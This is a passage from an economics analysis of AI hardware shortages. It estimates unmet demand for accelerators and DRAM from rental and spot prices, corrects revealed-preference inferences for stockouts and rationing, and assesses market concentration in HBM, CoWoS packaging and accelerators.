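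The three buyers from the first rationing example together want 100 accelerators at $30,000 each and 60 at $42,000 each, and the seller has 60. The table assumes that the seller divides these in proportion to orders and that each buyer's demand changes linearly with price.

| Buyer | Wants at $30,000 | Receives | Virtual price | Holds after resale at $42,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 | $46,000 | 35 |
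| B | 30 | 18 | $39,600 | 15 |
| C | 20 | 12 | $39,600 | 10 |

A values another unit more than B and C do, so it buys three from B and two from C. The resale price settles at $42,000, which becomes the virtual price for all three. If an analyst also knows that a $12,000 price cut adds 40 units of demand, they can infer from the resale price that true demand at $30,000 is 100 units.

Research on British rationing after the Second World War supports the approach. *Estimating demand elasticities under rationing* (2014) found that estimates of how consumers substituted between goods were misleading if they ignored rationing. Estimates based on virtual prices were similar to prewar estimates.

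Virtual prices also depend on what buyers can afford. At $46,000 each, A's 30 units would cost it $480,000 more than it pays now, and Neary and Roberts's calculation adds that sum to the buyer's income. A large cloud company could cover the difference from profits. A start-up with a fixed budget might offer less for a resold accelerator even though it needs one just as much.

Podkaminer (1984) objected in *A Generalized Theory of Household Behavior under Rationing* that virtual prices may not be unique when several goods are rationed. This problem plausibly applies to accelerators and electric power. If a working accelerator is worth $50,000 to a company that is short of both, the company could pay $40,000 for the chip and $10,000 for the power, or $30,000 and $20,000. An observer can infer only the total from the company's behaviour.

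### Rental prices for older GPUs

Buyers rarely resell accelerators in public, so rental prices are the closest available substitute for resale prices. The longest public series of rental prices covers Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. The figures below are in dollars per GPU-hour and come from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. On-demand customers rent by the hour without a commitment.

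| Month | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| February 2026 | 2.83 | Sold out | 1.80–2.35 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | Sold out | 2.00–2.70 |

The midpoint of the one-year range rose by 38%, from $1.70 to $2.35, while the composite index fell by 1%. The composite probably didn't reflect the rise because it gives extra weight to the largest cloud companies, whose prices change slowly. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, providers usually fix the on-demand price for long periods and let the share of GPUs in use vary, which makes that share a better sign of demand than the price. But once every GPU is rented out, the share can't rise any further, so it is censored too.

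SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers, sellers and providers each month for its contract prices, which cover the part of the market where most rentals happen. It also sells price data and arranges some of the deals. A one-year price also reflects expectations, because a customer who signs in March is paying for computing through the following winter and will pay more if it expects a worse shortage in the autumn.

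Customers who fear they won't be able to get GPUs later can create some of the shortage by keeping ones they aren't using. In early 2026, customers with on-demand GPUs refused to give them back. If customers rent all 100 GPUs in a market but leave 10 idle in case they need them later, and other customers are looking for 10, the market looks 10 short even though it has enough GPUs for everyone's current work.

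Rents can also rise because supply has fallen. SemiAnalysis reported that server makers raised prices by much more than the cost of their parts had risen, and that some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters as a result. Customers then had fewer GPUs to rent, even if their need for computing had not grown.

Quoted prices for the same GPU vary widely. In September 2026, an H100 cost about $7 an hour on demand at Azure and Amazon and $1.99 to $3.49 at RunPod, a specialist provider, according to *AquiLLM* (2026). At large cloud companies, spot rentals, which the provider can take back at short notice, are much cheaper than standard ones. *Spotlight* (2026) calculated June averages of $10.08 for standard H100 rentals and $2.87 for spot.

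The low spot price is misleading because customers often can't rent at it. *ShuntServe* (2026) monitored one Amazon region for six days in March and found enough H100s to run a very large language model only 28.64% of the time. It could never obtain a B200, the newer Blackwell GPU. Researchers who use spot prices should also record these failures, since a price at which no GPUs are available is a lower bound on the virtual price.

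Advertised prices can err in the other direction. In mid-October, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price across 36 listings from 34 providers was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The index gives more weight to large deals, which probably come with discounts.

### Rental prices for newer GPUs

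Prices for the B200 have risen faster but are less consistent. *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks* (Tunguz, 2026) reported Ornn marketplace data that put the B200 at $2.31 an hour in early March and $4.95 in late April. SemiAnalysis gave $3.68 for April, and had seen customers competing to pay $14 for spot B200s at Amazon in March. By 28 November the price was $9.52, according to *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026). Spot markets for new GPUs are thin, so a few urgent customers can move the price a lot.

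Ornn's figures also imply that rent for the H200, an older GPU, rose 55% in the same weeks, from $2.03 to $3.15. That is about half the B200's percentage increase. A shortage specific to Blackwell may explain part of the difference. Customers may also have found better uses for the B200's larger memory, which would raise its rent even if supply were ample.

Comparing rents across chip generations requires adjusting for quality. The B200's November rent was 3.5 times the H100's October rent, but the B200 has 192 GB of memory to the H100's 80 GB, so it cost about 1.4 times as much per gigabyte. Adjusting for computing speed would give a different ratio, and neither adjustment measures how readily customers switch between chips.

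Changes in what providers list can look like price changes. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) tracks posted prices for 17 GPU models at 75 providers. The median for the newest group of GPUs rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for the H100's group rose only from $1.35 to $1.60. But the newest group includes the B300 and RTX 5090, which were not yet on sale in October 2024, so much of its 157% increase probably comes from better GPUs joining the list.

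To turn rents into a virtual purchase price, an analyst also has to assume how long rents will stay high. The H100's one-year rent rose by $0.65 an hour, or about $5,700 a year for a GPU that is always rented. Buyers who expect the increase to last one year should be willing to pay up to $5,700 more for the GPU, while those who expect it to last four years should be willing to pay up to nearly $23,000 more, before discounting.

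### DRAM spot and contract prices

The gap between DRAM's contract and spot prices is another possible measure of unmet demand. Large buyers pay contract prices, while smaller buyers and traders use the spot market. On 27 November, an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip cost $42.71 on the spot market and a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $60.33, according to 권 (2026), in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*. The older DDR4 was 42% more expensive per gigabit, so neither chip's price represents DRAM as a whole.

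DDR4 spot prices were about 63% to 70% above contract prices in November, according to *Demand destruction is now measurable* (Hetzscholdt, 2026). Anthropic's AI model Claude compiled that report from other sources, so the estimate needs confirmation. If it is right, the contract price was about $25 to $26 per chip.

The gap between spot and contract prices overstates how far contract prices are below the level that would clear the whole market. Suppose makers sell 95 of 100 chips under contract and 5 on the spot market. Another buyer who wants one chip adds 1% to total demand but 20% to spot demand, so the spot price may jump.

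Changes in DRAM prices can also mislead. Read reported in *Memory Spot Price Update* that in June buyers were unwilling to follow higher spot quotes and trading was subdued. By late November, spot prices were slipping. If prices simply followed excess demand, this would mean the shortage was ending. But in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, Han (2026) described a worsening shortage, with makers restricting shipments. Industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. This probably doesn't refer to total output, since SK hynix expected its shipments to grow by around 25% in the fourth quarter. It may refer to the supply left for buyers without long-term agreements.

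Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reported that TrendForce expected contract prices to rise by 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts for 2027, in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), add up to a further rise of 8% to 31%. Contract prices would still end 2027 well below November's spot price. If the forecasts are right, either spot prices will fall or makers will keep rationing their contract customers.

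Cancelled orders are a more direct test of unmet demand. 권 reported that some Chinese cloud companies cut orders for server DRAM that their long-term contracts didn't cover, and North American companies took the chips. The North American companies evidently wanted more DRAM than they had been getting. When Chinese companies also cut their orders for flash storage, extra North American orders did not make up the difference, and TrendForce forecast falling prices. There was much less unmet demand for flash than for DRAM.

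### Usage limits and waiting lists

AI developers ration computing too, by limiting how much each subscriber can use. Censored-sales methods suit this case because many subscribers never reach the limit. Suppose a plan allows 100 units a month, 20% of subscribers reach that limit, and use among the rest is spread evenly. The likelihood method estimates that monthly demand per subscriber has a maximum of 125 units and an average of 62.5. Average use is 60 units, so unmet demand is only about 4% of use.

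Part of that demand exists only because subscribers pay nothing extra for additional use. Those who want more than the limit allows can often buy it at the posted price per token, the unit of text that a model processes. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* therefore treats that price as the marginal price of further use. A subscriber who reaches the limit and declines to pay the posted price has no unmet demand at that price. Developers can also change the limit, so more subscribers may reach it without wanting more than before.

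A developer turning away paying customers is stronger evidence of unmet demand. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March that Anthropic had added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February and would have added more with more computing capacity, but they did not estimate how much more. Waiting lists are weaker evidence because joining one is usually free and people can join several, much as buyers duplicate orders.

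### A range for unmet demand

To turn a price gap into a quantity, an analyst needs to know how strongly buyers respond to price. Economists measure this as elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% price increase reduces demand by about 5%. If elasticity is the same at every price, then

true demand = supply × (virtual price ÷ seller's price)^elasticity

The table gives unmet demand for every 100 accelerators supplied. It assumes that the market was in balance before rents rose, that the seller's price has not changed since, and that the value of an accelerator rises in proportion to its expected rent. In the first row, buyers expect the 38% increase in H100 rents to last for one year of the accelerator's four-year life, and in the second, for all four years. The third row uses the B200's 114% increase, also for all four years.

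| Virtual price above seller's price | Elasticity 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 38% | 7 | 17 | 38 | 62 |
| 114% | 16 | 46 | 114 | 213 |

With the same 38% price gap, unmet demand ranges from 7 to 62. The shortage is smaller if buyers are less sensitive to price, because few of them would have dropped out as the price rose. The estimate also depends on the shape of the demand curve. If demand follows a straight line through the point where elasticity is 0.5, unmet demand in the last row is 27 instead of 46.

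There is very little public evidence on elasticity. SemiAnalysis called demand for AI computing "relatively inelastic (for now)", arguing that AI tools return several times what they cost. Demand for accelerators should be less elastic than demand for computing, because accelerators are only part of the cost of computing. If they make up half of that cost, an elasticity of 1 for computing implies about 0.5 for accelerators.

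Data from the shortage can't show how elastic demand is, because demand was growing too fast. In the third quarter of 2026, world DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier while shipments were up only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Buyers therefore bought slightly more memory at 4.5 times the price. These figures are consistent with demand at the old price having grown to 2.2 times its earlier level, if elasticity was 0.5, or to 1.4 times, if it was 0.2.

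Cloud companies' budgets suggest that their demand for memory has low price elasticity. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that their capital spending would rise by 50% in 2027 and that memory's share of it would grow from 47% to 68%. Spending on memory would more than double, while spending on everything else would fall by about 9%.

An analyst on TSMC's July call suggested a shortfall of 30% to 50% of supply, which offers a rough check, although it covers more than accelerators. Unmet demand of 40 per 100 units supplied implies a virtual price 40% above the seller's price if the elasticity is 1, about twice the seller's price if it is 0.5, and more than five times the seller's price if it is 0.2. Rents rose far less than fivefold in early 2026. By November, the B200 price that EconoTimes reported was 4.1 times Ornn's early-March figure, which implies unmet demand of 33 per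 100 at an elasticity of 0.2, but the two prices may not measure the same thing.

A reasonable estimate of unmet demand in late 2026 is 15 to 50 accelerators for every 100 supplied. Assuming an elasticity of 0.5, the lower end fits the H100's rent increase and the upper end fits the B200's rent increase in the spring. If buyers expect high rents to last only a year, unmet demand could be as low as 5 per 100 supplied.

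## Working out which accelerators buyers prefer

Even a good estimate of unmet demand doesn't show which chips the disappointed buyers wanted. Economists usually work out what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. If a company buys chip A when it could have had chip B, it must have preferred A at those prices. But if B had sold out, the purchase shows only that the company preferred A to buying nothing.

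Suppose 100 buyers want one accelerator each. Eighty prefer A and 20 prefer B, but all of them would accept the other chip. Sellers have 40 As and 50 Bs, so all 90 chips sell and ten buyers get nothing. A's share of sales is 40 out of 90, or 44%, though 80% of buyers prefer it. At least 30 of the 50 who buy B would have preferred A.

Sales would be the same if 80 buyers preferred B and 20 preferred A. When both chips sell out, sales equal supply, so an analyst can't use them to tell which chip is more popular.

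| Chips available | Do buyers accept the other chip? | A sold | B sold | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 A, 100 B | Not needed | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| 40 A, 50 B | Yes | 40 | 50 | 44% |
| 40 A, 50 B | No | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| 100 A, 5 B | Yes | 95 | 5 | 95% |

In the last row, B is the scarce chip, and A looks more popular than it is. The third row is more informative than the second because 30 B chips are left over, so buyers who couldn't get A could have taken a B but didn't.

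### Correcting for products that were out of stock

Shops and airlines have the same problem when a product or fare sells out. *Estimating primary demand for substitutable products from sales transaction data* (Vulcano, van Ryzin and Ratliff, 2009) divides a product's sales into first-choice purchases and purchases by customers who wanted something else. The method needs sales in each period, a record of which products were available, and an outside estimate of the seller's market share.

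The method gives each product a weight, v, and gives a weight of 1 to buying elsewhere or not at all. The chance that a customer picks A is then

v(A) ÷ (1 + the weights of all available products)

Suppose chip A has a weight of 4, chip B has a weight of 1, and 120 customers come each week. In the first week both chips are in stock, and the seller sells 80 As and 20 Bs. In the second week A is out of stock, and the seller sells 60 Bs. Over the two weeks, the seller records 80 sales of each chip.

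A sixth of customers choose B when A is in stock, and half do when it isn't. So only a third of the 60 people who bought B in the second week, or 20, had it as their first choice. The other 40 wanted A, as did another 40 who left without buying from this seller. First-choice demand over the two weeks is therefore 160 for A and 40 for B, which gives A 80% of first-choice demand, compared with 50% of sales.

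An analyst who doesn't know the weights can guess them from raw sales, use the guess to divide the sales, calculate new weights from the result, and repeat. In this example, the estimate of A's share starts at 50%, rises to 68%, 74% and 77%, and settles at 80%. The outside market share affects the volume of demand. If half of customers, instead of a sixth, bought elsewhere or not at all even with both chips in stock, A's hidden demand in the second week would be 144 instead of 80, but the ratio between the two chips would stay the same.

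Many airlines have used a simpler rule, which divides a product's sales by the share of time it was available. That rule would double A's sales to 160 but leave B's at 80, counting 40 customers twice.

The four-to-one ratio comes entirely from the first week, when customers could choose between the chips. Buyers of the newest accelerators have rarely had that choice. The method also treats a product as available either to everyone or to no one in each period, whereas a rationed accelerator is available to only some buyers.

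Another weakness is the assumption that customers who can't get one product switch to the others in proportion to those products' popularity. Suppose 60 of 100 buyers prefer Nvidia's B200, 30 prefer a TPU and 10 prefer Nvidia's older H200. If the B200 sells out and everyone still buys something, the model predicts that 45 of the 60 will switch to TPUs and 15 to the H200. But buyers with software written for Nvidia would probably favour the H200. Vulcano and colleagues warn of a similar problem with flights, where a traveller who can't get a seat at 7 a.m. may not want one at 7 p.m.

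*Demand Estimation Under Incomplete Product Availability* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2008) measured how much these corrections matter, using data from 54 snack machines at Arizona State University that reported their stock about every four hours. The first version of its model assumed that every product was always available. The second discarded the periods in which a product ran out at an unknown time. The third kept those periods and estimated which sales came before the product ran out and which came after.

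Chocolate doughnuts were out of stock about a fifth of the time. In one specification, the third version raised their predicted weekly sales in a full machine from 8.8 to 10.6. Its estimate of the profit lost when popular snacks ran out was also 8% to 12% higher than the first version's.

Discarding the periods when snacks ran out made the estimates worse, because products tend to run out when demand is highest. Without those periods, the estimates implied that only 3% to 9% of customers would buy another snack if their first choice was missing, compared with 25% to 36% in the corrected estimates. An analyst of accelerators who drops the quarters with the worst shortages would make the same mistake.

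Accelerator sellers choose whom to supply, and the customers they favour may be the ones who like their chips most. Shortages therefore may not fall on buyers at random, whereas a vending machine with a given starting stock runs out of doughnuts largely by chance.

### When the analyst can't see what buyers were offered

Outsiders rarely know which accelerators a buyer could have bought. If 40 of 100 buyers purchase accelerator A, the other 60 may not have wanted it or may have been unable to get it.

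Agarwal and Somaini (2025), in *Demand Analysis under Latent Choice Constraints*, proved that an analyst can separate what buyers want from what they can get if the data include two kinds of variables. One must affect what buyers want but not what they can get, and the other must do the reverse. If either is missing, the analyst has to make stronger assumptions.

Agarwal and Somaini applied this to kidney dialysis in California, where clinics have limited places and Medicare, the public insurer, pays most of the cost. Patients prefer a clinic near home, and they assume that distance doesn't affect whether the clinic accepts a patient. A clinic with more patients than usual is less likely to accept a new one, and Agarwal and Somaini assume that a brief rise in patient numbers doesn't make the clinic less attractive.

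By one estimate, a patient's first-choice clinic accepts them only 59.1% of the time. A model that ignored this made the largest clinics look the most desirable. Treating crowding as something patients disliked, rather than as a limit on who gets in, did little to fix the error. The accelerator designer with the most packaging capacity is like a large clinic, so an analyst who ignores rationing will tend to overestimate how much buyers prefer its chips.

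A packaging fault might serve as a variable that affects the availability of accelerators but not buyers' preferences. Yield problems with CoWoS-L packaging in 2024 reduced the supply of Blackwell chips without changing what a working chip could do. A variable that affects only preferences is harder to find. A company that has written a lot of software for Nvidia chips is more likely to want them, but Nvidia may also give loyal customers priority, which would affect availability too.

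Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Discrete Choice and Welfare Analysis with Unobserved Choice Sets*, instead use repeated choices by the same buyers. They assume that the buyers' sets of options are nested, so that a buyer with better access can get everything a buyer with worse access can. This could be roughly true among Nvidia's customers. The assumption fails when one developer can get TPUs but not Blackwells and another can get Blackwells but not TPUs.

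### Google's lower TPU target

Google reportedly cut its 2026 production target for TPUs from about 4 million to 3 million. Briefly's *Here's Why Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Holds the Keys to AI's Explosive Growth* attributes the report to the Korea Economic Daily, which blamed limited access to TSMC's CoWoS packaging. *Google Slashes 2026 TPU Target 25% Due to Taiwan Semiconductor CoWoS Bottleneck*, from the investor news feed Rallies, adds that Nvidia held more than half of CoWoS capacity through 2027.

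Forecasters described the same problem, though both accounts are second-hand. Liu and Chen, in *Google TPU demand remains strong, but CoWoS and memory cap 2026 production*, expected high demand for TPUs through 2027. According to Wccftech's *Google TPU May Deliver Impressive Performance*, the research firm Fubon predicted lower TPU shipments in 2026 than most analysts did, mainly because of CoWoS.

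If other designers made 9 million accelerators that year, the reported cut of a million TPUs would lower Google's share of production from 31% to 25% with no change in what customers wanted. At 16 packages per wafer, a million TPUs need about 63,000 CoWoS wafers, only 5% of a year's output at 100,000 wafers a month. TSMC could have packaged them by giving its other customers slightly less, so if the reports are right, the cut depended on how TSMC divided its capacity as well as on the total. TrendForce reports that Google ordered components late, which suggests that part of Nvidia's advantage came from booking early.

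Google's later plans also suggest that it wanted more TPUs than it could get. *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027* (Duprey, 2026) reported a forecast that implies a starting volume of about 2.9 million, close to the reduced target. *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*, from Tom's Hardware, reported that Fubon put Google's demand for its ninth-generation TPU at 12 to 15 million and doubted that TSMC could make them all. These forecasts could be as inflated as any order book.

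A booking with Intel would be firmer evidence of Google's demand. Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly books Intel for more than 3 million TPUs in 2028* says that CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging, has been oversubscribed for more than two years. Google may have gone to Intel because TSMC was full, so the booking doesn't show that Google prefers Intel's packaging.

Production shares are still some evidence of what buyers prefer, because TSMC takes its customers' needs into account. In September, Chen reported that Amazon's chip unit had received more 3-nanometre capacity after sending TSMC more AI chip designs. If a designer's share rises for several years while all its rivals are also requesting more capacity, buyers probably want its chips.

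Google's enthusiasm for TPUs is weak evidence about what other companies want. DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* (2026) reports that Google Cloud's chief, Thomas Kurian, said its AI servers pay for themselves in under two years, and in under one year if they use in-house chips such as TPUs. Kurian sells TPUs, so he has a reason to praise them. Even if his figures are right, the faster payback may come from price, since Google doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin on its own chips, while an outside customer has to pay Google's margin.

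### Developers that use several kinds of chip

Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. It may like all three about equally, or each may suit a different task. A developer would also use a mix of chips if it wanted only GPUs but could get just half of what it needed.

An executive at the neocloud CoreWeave pointed out in The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* that Google, Anthropic and Meta are the largest users of TPUs and also among the largest buyers of GPUs. He concluded that renting out Nvidia GPUs would always be a good business. His inference is reasonable up to a point, because these companies keep buying GPUs even though they have an alternative, but their purchases don't show how many GPUs they would buy if TPUs were plentiful.

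Executives from the neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda told The Information that they had no plans to adopt TPUs soon. A refusal is useful evidence in a shortage because it usually means the buyer had a choice. Here, Google had tried to place TPUs with neoclouds, including CoreWeave, mostly without success. But Nvidia is the main supplier of all three companies, an important investor in them and in some cases a large customer, so they may be protecting that relationship. By July, Google was stepping up its efforts to win over Nvidia-backed cloud companies, according to Chen (2026), in *Google reportedly ramps up TPU push to court Nvidia-backed cloud providers*.

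Nebius's chief revenue officer, Marc Boroditsky, said that 99% of the demand his company sees is for Nvidia GPUs. That figure covers only the customers who approach Nebius. Suppose 30 of 100 developers prefer TPUs and the rest prefer Nvidia GPUs. If 29 of those 30 go straight to Google Cloud and the other 71 developers go to Nebius, about 99% of Nebius's customers will want Nvidia, compared with 70% of all the developers.

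Boroditsky added that the few people who ask about TPUs are often former Google employees who have used them. Other customers may have rejected TPUs or never thought about them. *Demand Estimation under Uncertain Consideration Sets* (Jagabathula, Mitrofanov and Vulcano, 2019) notes that a customer may not buy a product because the seller didn't offer it or because the customer didn't consider it. More supply would solve only the first problem.

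### Software, delivery dates and bargaining

A buyer may choose a chip for reasons other than its price and performance. Suppose a company needs 10,000 accelerators and its software runs only on chip A. Rewriting the software for chip B would cost $60 million, or $6,000 per chip. But chip A would arrive six months later than chip B, and the company estimates that the delay would cost $5,000 per chip.

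| Per chip | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the computing | $50,000 | $46,000 |
| Price | $30,000 | $22,000 |
| Gain before other costs | $20,000 | $24,000 |
| Cost of rewriting software | $0 | $6,000 |
| Cost of late delivery | $5,000 | $0 |
| Final gain | $15,000 | $18,000 |

On price and performance alone, the company would choose B. Including the cost of new software puts A ahead by $2,000, and including the cost of A's late delivery then puts B ahead by $3,000. If A's seller caught up with its orders, the company would switch to A even though neither chip had changed.

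Whether to count software lock-in as part of preference depends on the question. A forecast of next year's sales should include it, because buyers will still face the cost of switching, but a forecast of what would happen if software moved easily between chips should not. Boroditsky knows of several companies working on tools to make software easier to move, and expects buyers to use a wider range of chips in the long run.

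Lock-in also affects small buyers more. The $60 million rewrite costs $120,000 per chip for a company that needs 500 accelerators, but only $600 per chip for one that needs 100,000. This may be why the main TPU users are large companies. Their choices are therefore a poor guide to what a start-up would do, even if the start-up rates the chips the same way they do.

A large buyer may also use a second chip to bargain. Suppose a company needs 100,000 accelerators and can get only 10,000 Bs. Both chips would arrive on time, and the other figures are the same. Each B is worth $2,000 less to the company than an A, so buying 10,000 Bs instead of As costs it $20 million. If A's seller responds with a discount of $1,000 on the other 90,000 chips, the company saves $90 million. Its purchase of B is then weak evidence of whether it likes B. In a shortage, A's seller might offer earlier delivery instead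 of a discount, which outsiders would find even harder to see.

### Chinese buyers

American export rules have kept Nvidia's best accelerators out of China. After Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the weaker H20 in 2025, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying it. Sales figures therefore don't show whether Chinese companies buy local chips because they prefer them or because of that pressure.

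Suppose 100 Chinese buyers would all choose Nvidia's best chip if they could get it. Among chips that are legal to import or made in China, 70 of them prefer the H20 and 30 prefer a Huawei chip. If official pressure leaves only 10 of those 70 free to choose the H20, and the other 60 buy from Huawei, Huawei's share is 90%. An analyst might conclude from this that Huawei had caught up with Nvidia, though only 30% of buyers prefer its chip to the H20 and none prefer it to Nvidia's best chip.

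Analysts could learn more from the choices companies make in other countries. If a Chinese company trains its models on rented Nvidia GPUs in Southeast Asia while buying Huawei chips at home, the difference probably reflects the restrictions. But the company may also keep its most sensitive work in China and choose its chips there for security.

### Evidence that would tell more

The clearest evidence of what buyers prefer would come from those who could have had either of two chips on the same date. Google Cloud rents out both TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, so its records of what customers chose when both were available would be more useful than any market share figure. Customers who had already written software for one of the chips would have to be counted separately. Cloud companies don't usually publish such records, but a regulator could request them.

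Analysts can also watch what buyers do when a shortage ends. Suppose chip B makes up half of a developer's new chips while chip A is scarce, but only 10% once A is plentiful. If prices and products haven't changed, about four-fifths of the Bs were substitutes for A. If B's share stays at half, the developer may prefer the mixture, or may have already paid to rewrite its software and see no reason to switch back. New orders are a better guide than the chips in use, because a developer will keep running the Bs it already owns.

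Payments for earlier delivery put a dollar value on the preference only if the buyer had an alternative. If a company pays an extra $5,000 to get A immediately and no other chip is available, the payment shows how urgently it needs computing. If it could have had B immediately for $22,000 and instead pays $35,000 for A, then A is worth at least $13,000 more to it than B, including any savings on software. Nvidia says it doesn't sell to the highest bidder, so analysts are more likely to find such premiums in rental and resale markets than in Nvidia's own sales.

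## Judging whether scarcity concentrates the market

A company that holds scarce capacity wins customers who might have chosen a competitor. Competition authorities want to know whether that advantage will outlast the shortage, and they usually start by measuring how concentrated the market already is.

### The concentration index

The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). An analyst squares each firm's market share in per cent and adds the results, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and close to zero for a market of many tiny firms. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for most layers of the AI supply chain. For HBM he gives 4,174, with 57% for the largest of the three makers. The other two must have about 22% and 21%, because no other whole-number split fits:

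57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here 2.4. Under American merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800, and an increase of more than 100 points from a merger is significant. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares, so combining the two smaller HBM makers would add 2 × 22 × 21 = 924 points.

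Three equal firms would score 3,333, so a market with only three makers is always above the threshold, however hard they compete. The HBM shares are from 2025, and Samsung has probably overtaken SK hynix since then. If the shares are now 42%, 36% and 22%, the index is 3,544, still nearly twice the threshold, but a change of leader within about a year is a sign of real rivalry.

Akimitsu repeats a warning from the economist Carl Shapiro that a high index may only mean that efficient firms have won more customers. Shortages also make the index harder to interpret, because sales then depend on supply. In the earlier example where 80% of buyers preferred chip A, the index would be 6,800 if everyone got their first choice. The index calculated from actual sales would be anywhere from 5,062 to 9,050, depending on which chip was scarce.

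### Checking the published figures

These are Akimitsu's figures, except that he gives no index for accelerators. The one here is the square of the largest share.

| Market | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | 63% for the top three | 1,410 |
| HBM | 57% | 4,174 |
| AI accelerators | 86% | At least 7,396 |
| CoWoS packaging | 90% | 8,100 |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | 100% | 10,000 |

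The accelerator figure depends on what counts as the market. Suppose Nvidia sells 8 million accelerators and its rivals sell 1 million, while Google and Amazon make another 4 million mainly for their own data centres. Counting Google's and Amazon's chips lowers Nvidia's share from 89% to 62%, and the square of its share from about 7,900 to 3,800. Chips on open sale are the relevant market for a start-up choosing what to buy, but all chips made is a better measure for forecasting who will control computing power.

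The 90% figure for packaging may be out of date. Investors' mid-range estimates from June 2026 were 130,000 wafers a month at TSMC and 55,000 at outside firms, which would give TSMC a 70% share and a contribution to the index of about 4,900. But some of the outside firms do work that TSMC passes on to them. If TSMC decides whose chips they package, 90% is the better measure of its control.

Akimitsu's 92% figure for leading-edge factories is Taiwan's share of world production, so it measures exposure to an earthquake or a blockade better than it measures any company's market power. He cites 2021 research for it, although a note describes the table as 2025 market figures. Epoch AI estimates a single company's share, putting TSMC at about 90% of advanced production, which gives a concentration index of at least 8,100.

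The cloud figure covers all cloud services, most of which don't need accelerators. Akimitsu calls it a proxy because it measures revenue instead of installed computing power. A company could have a modest share of cloud revenue and a large share of the newest GPUs.

### How a shortage favours large buyers

Suppliers in a shortage can ask for money in advance. Suppose a memory maker wants $300 million of a $1 billion order paid a year in advance. A large company that borrows at 5% pays $15 million in interest, and a start-up that borrows at 15% pays $45 million. The extra $30 million is 3% of the order, which a maker of profitable accelerators could afford. The greater barrier for the start-up is raising the $300 million. Volume commitments also put start-ups at a disadvantage, because a company with several products can use surplus memory elsewhere, while a start-up with a single chip may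 have to write it off.

Foundries also choose among their customers. Chiam and colleagues called TSMC a "kingmaker" for N3, and wrote that AI companies had clear priority over phone makers in 2026. AI chips bring in more money because they are larger and need more complex packaging. They have driven most of TSMC's growth, and AI developers' commitments let TSMC plan years ahead. These are ordinary commercial reasons, but they favour the accelerator designers with the largest and steadiest orders. A designer that can't get enough capacity can't quickly switch foundries because, according to TrendForce, companies finalise most chip designs one to three years in advance.

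TSMC also has a reason not to favour its biggest customer. If Nvidia's rivals failed, TSMC would depend on one buyer, which could then press for lower prices.

One customer can reserve a large share of packaging capacity. Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* relays a DIGITIMES report that Nvidia had booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's capacity. Epoch AI estimated total CoWoS capacity for 2025 at only 645,000 wafers. If capacity rose steadily from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers a month during 2026, TSMC could process 1.2 million that year. At the midpoint of the reported range, Nvidia would have about 69% of them, leaving 375,000 for other customers. Google's original target of 4 million TPUs would take 250,000 of those at 16 packages per wafer, leaving 125,000 for AMD, Amazon and everyone else.

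Nvidia may not receive all the capacity it booked, and it may have asked for more than it expected to get. Still, a rival planning a new chip has to work with the capacity TSMC says is left.

Accelerator sellers have similar power over cloud companies, because a cloud that gets chips first can sign customers first. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, denies steering chips to chosen clouds, but Nvidia can also help a cloud grow by financing it. In August 2026, LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* reported that Nvidia could face a lawsuit over anticompetitive practices because of its financing for neoclouds.

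This help would probably make the cloud market look more competitive. If every existing cloud company lost a tenth of its share to many small newcomers, the index would fall from 1,410 to about 1,140. But the newcomers would depend on Nvidia for chips and some of their funding, and the cloud index doesn't measure that dependence.

### When a reservation shuts rivals out

A company can gain by making its rivals' inputs scarcer or more expensive, even if it has no better use for those inputs itself. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, after work by Steven Salop and David Scheffman in the 1980s. When a company controls an input and keeps rivals from getting it at all, economists call it foreclosure.

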